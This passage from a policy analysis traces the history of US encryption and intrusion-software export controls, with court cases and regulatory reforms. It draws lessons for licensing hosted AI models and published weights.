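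The official statistics made the system look more lenient than it was. Officials said they approved nearly all applications within weeks, but companies said they did not apply when informal talks suggested they would be refused, and that these talks took much longer than the formal process. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence because they feared harming their next application. Figures on AI licences could mislead in the same way, particularly if officials settle most cases by telephone.

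### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it openly. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish violated the First Amendment. The trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and later found both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them unconstitutional.

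A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in May 1999. According to the Internet Library, the panel objected mainly to the rules' procedures, which did not adequately limit how long officials could take over an application or an appeal. One of the two judges in the majority also saw merit in the dissent. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) records that the court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the case went back to the trial judge, who ended it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

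In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), an appeal ruling that stood, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes a computer do something. But the court said national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

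The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. These cases would help a developer who wanted to publish training code, which other programmers can read. They would help less with model weights, because no one can read a trillion numbers as an explanation. A developer could argue that researchers study weights and share findings through them, but a court would have to extend *Junger* to accept that argument. The cases also show that a government can avoid a final ruling by changing its rules. Similarly, BIS withdrew the June 2026 order, which restored a customer's access before a judge could decide the customer's lawsuit.

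### From licences to reports

In January 2000 the Commerce Department replaced most encryption licences with a technical review and reports after export (Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, 2000).

| Export | Requirement from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Retail products, to any customer | Technical review, then reports on some sales |
| Other finished products, to companies and individuals | Technical review, then reports on some sales |
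| Other finished products, to foreign governments | Licence |
| Any product, to an American company's foreign subsidiary | No review |
| Publicly available source code, free of royalties | Notice of its internet address, or a copy, by the time of export |

Restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. Exporters could sell to companies and individuals 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the agency objected, so a slow review no longer blocked a sale. In October 2000 the government dropped this wait for most exports to the EU and eight other countries.

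The Bureau of Export Administration handled 1,094 licence applications in fiscal year 2000, 37% fewer than the year before, and refused nine, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It also processed 680 requests for review of strong encryption in about eight and a half months. It still described the controls as effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. It admitted that they were harder to enforce for open-source code than for commercial products, whose sales leave records.

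Later changes relied more on reporting. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies export most products as soon as they registered, provided they submitted a yearly list of the products they had classified themselves. It later dropped the separate registration, and in 2021 it ended the notice requirement for public source code that uses standard encryption. Some sensitive products still need a 30-day classification request and sales reports twice a year.

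### The control on intrusion software

Governments repeated some of the same mistakes in 2013, when they added a control on "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. It applied to tools for producing or controlling intrusion software and to technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

Security researchers objected that they used much the same tools and knowledge to protect people. A researcher often writes code that exploits a flaw to show a software maker that the flaw is real, and the software maker may be in another country. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

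The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shelved its proposed rule on intrusion software, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the wording on tools that operate intrusion software. The American rules took effect only in March 2022. They allow most cybersecurity exports under a licence exception but set tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

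The control was of some use against its intended targets. Italy, which applied it through EU law, withdrew a general export licence from the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But American officials took more than eight years to write a rule that distinguished attackers from defenders reasonably well. Licensing AI models that can find software flaws would raise the same problem, and the purpose of a sale would be even less clear, because attackers and defenders can use the same model.

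### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between encryption programs and hosted AI models is that a developer can switch off a hosted model. The June 2026 order took two hosted models offline worldwide within hours. Once a copy of an encryption program had left the country, however, its users could keep using and copying it without the supplier.

Sending an encryption program abroad was hard to prevent, but it was plainly an export. Answering a foreigner's prompt may not count as one, even though developers can easily prevent it. Hoefer points out that the rules assume a separate transfer of an identifiable item, which describes a program on a disk much better than continuous access to a model.

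Published weights are much more like encryption code, since nobody can recall them, but they are harder to use. An ordinary computer could run strong encryption in the 1990s, while a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and needs at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Controls on chips can therefore limit how widely people use the largest published models, though not small ones that run on a single machine.

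Frontier models are also much harder to replace than encryption products. A few good programmers could write encryption products from a published algorithm, which is why 35 countries had them by 1999. Training a frontier model takes a large computing cluster, and only a handful of companies have done it. A licence requirement could therefore delay the spread of a leading model for longer than the encryption controls delayed a typical product, if no foreign developer was close to matching it.

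If officials allowed only a weaker version of a model abroad, developers might sell that version at home as well, as Netscape in effect did with its browser. An old hosted model would be easier to withdraw than weak encryption was, because its developer can retire it in a day without waiting for thousands of website operators to change their settings.

The reform of 2000 is a useful model for hosted AI. A review with a deadline gives officials information without letting them delay a product indefinitely, and they can still act later if they missed something. The American AI Security Act now before Congress takes a similar approach. But an encryption reviewer could start from the algorithm and key length, while a model's dangerous abilities may take weeks of testing to find. For published weights, a notice at the time of release, like the one for open-source encryption, would come too late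 for officials to test the model first. They would need access to it well before the developer posted it, and the power to stop the release if they found dangerous abilities.
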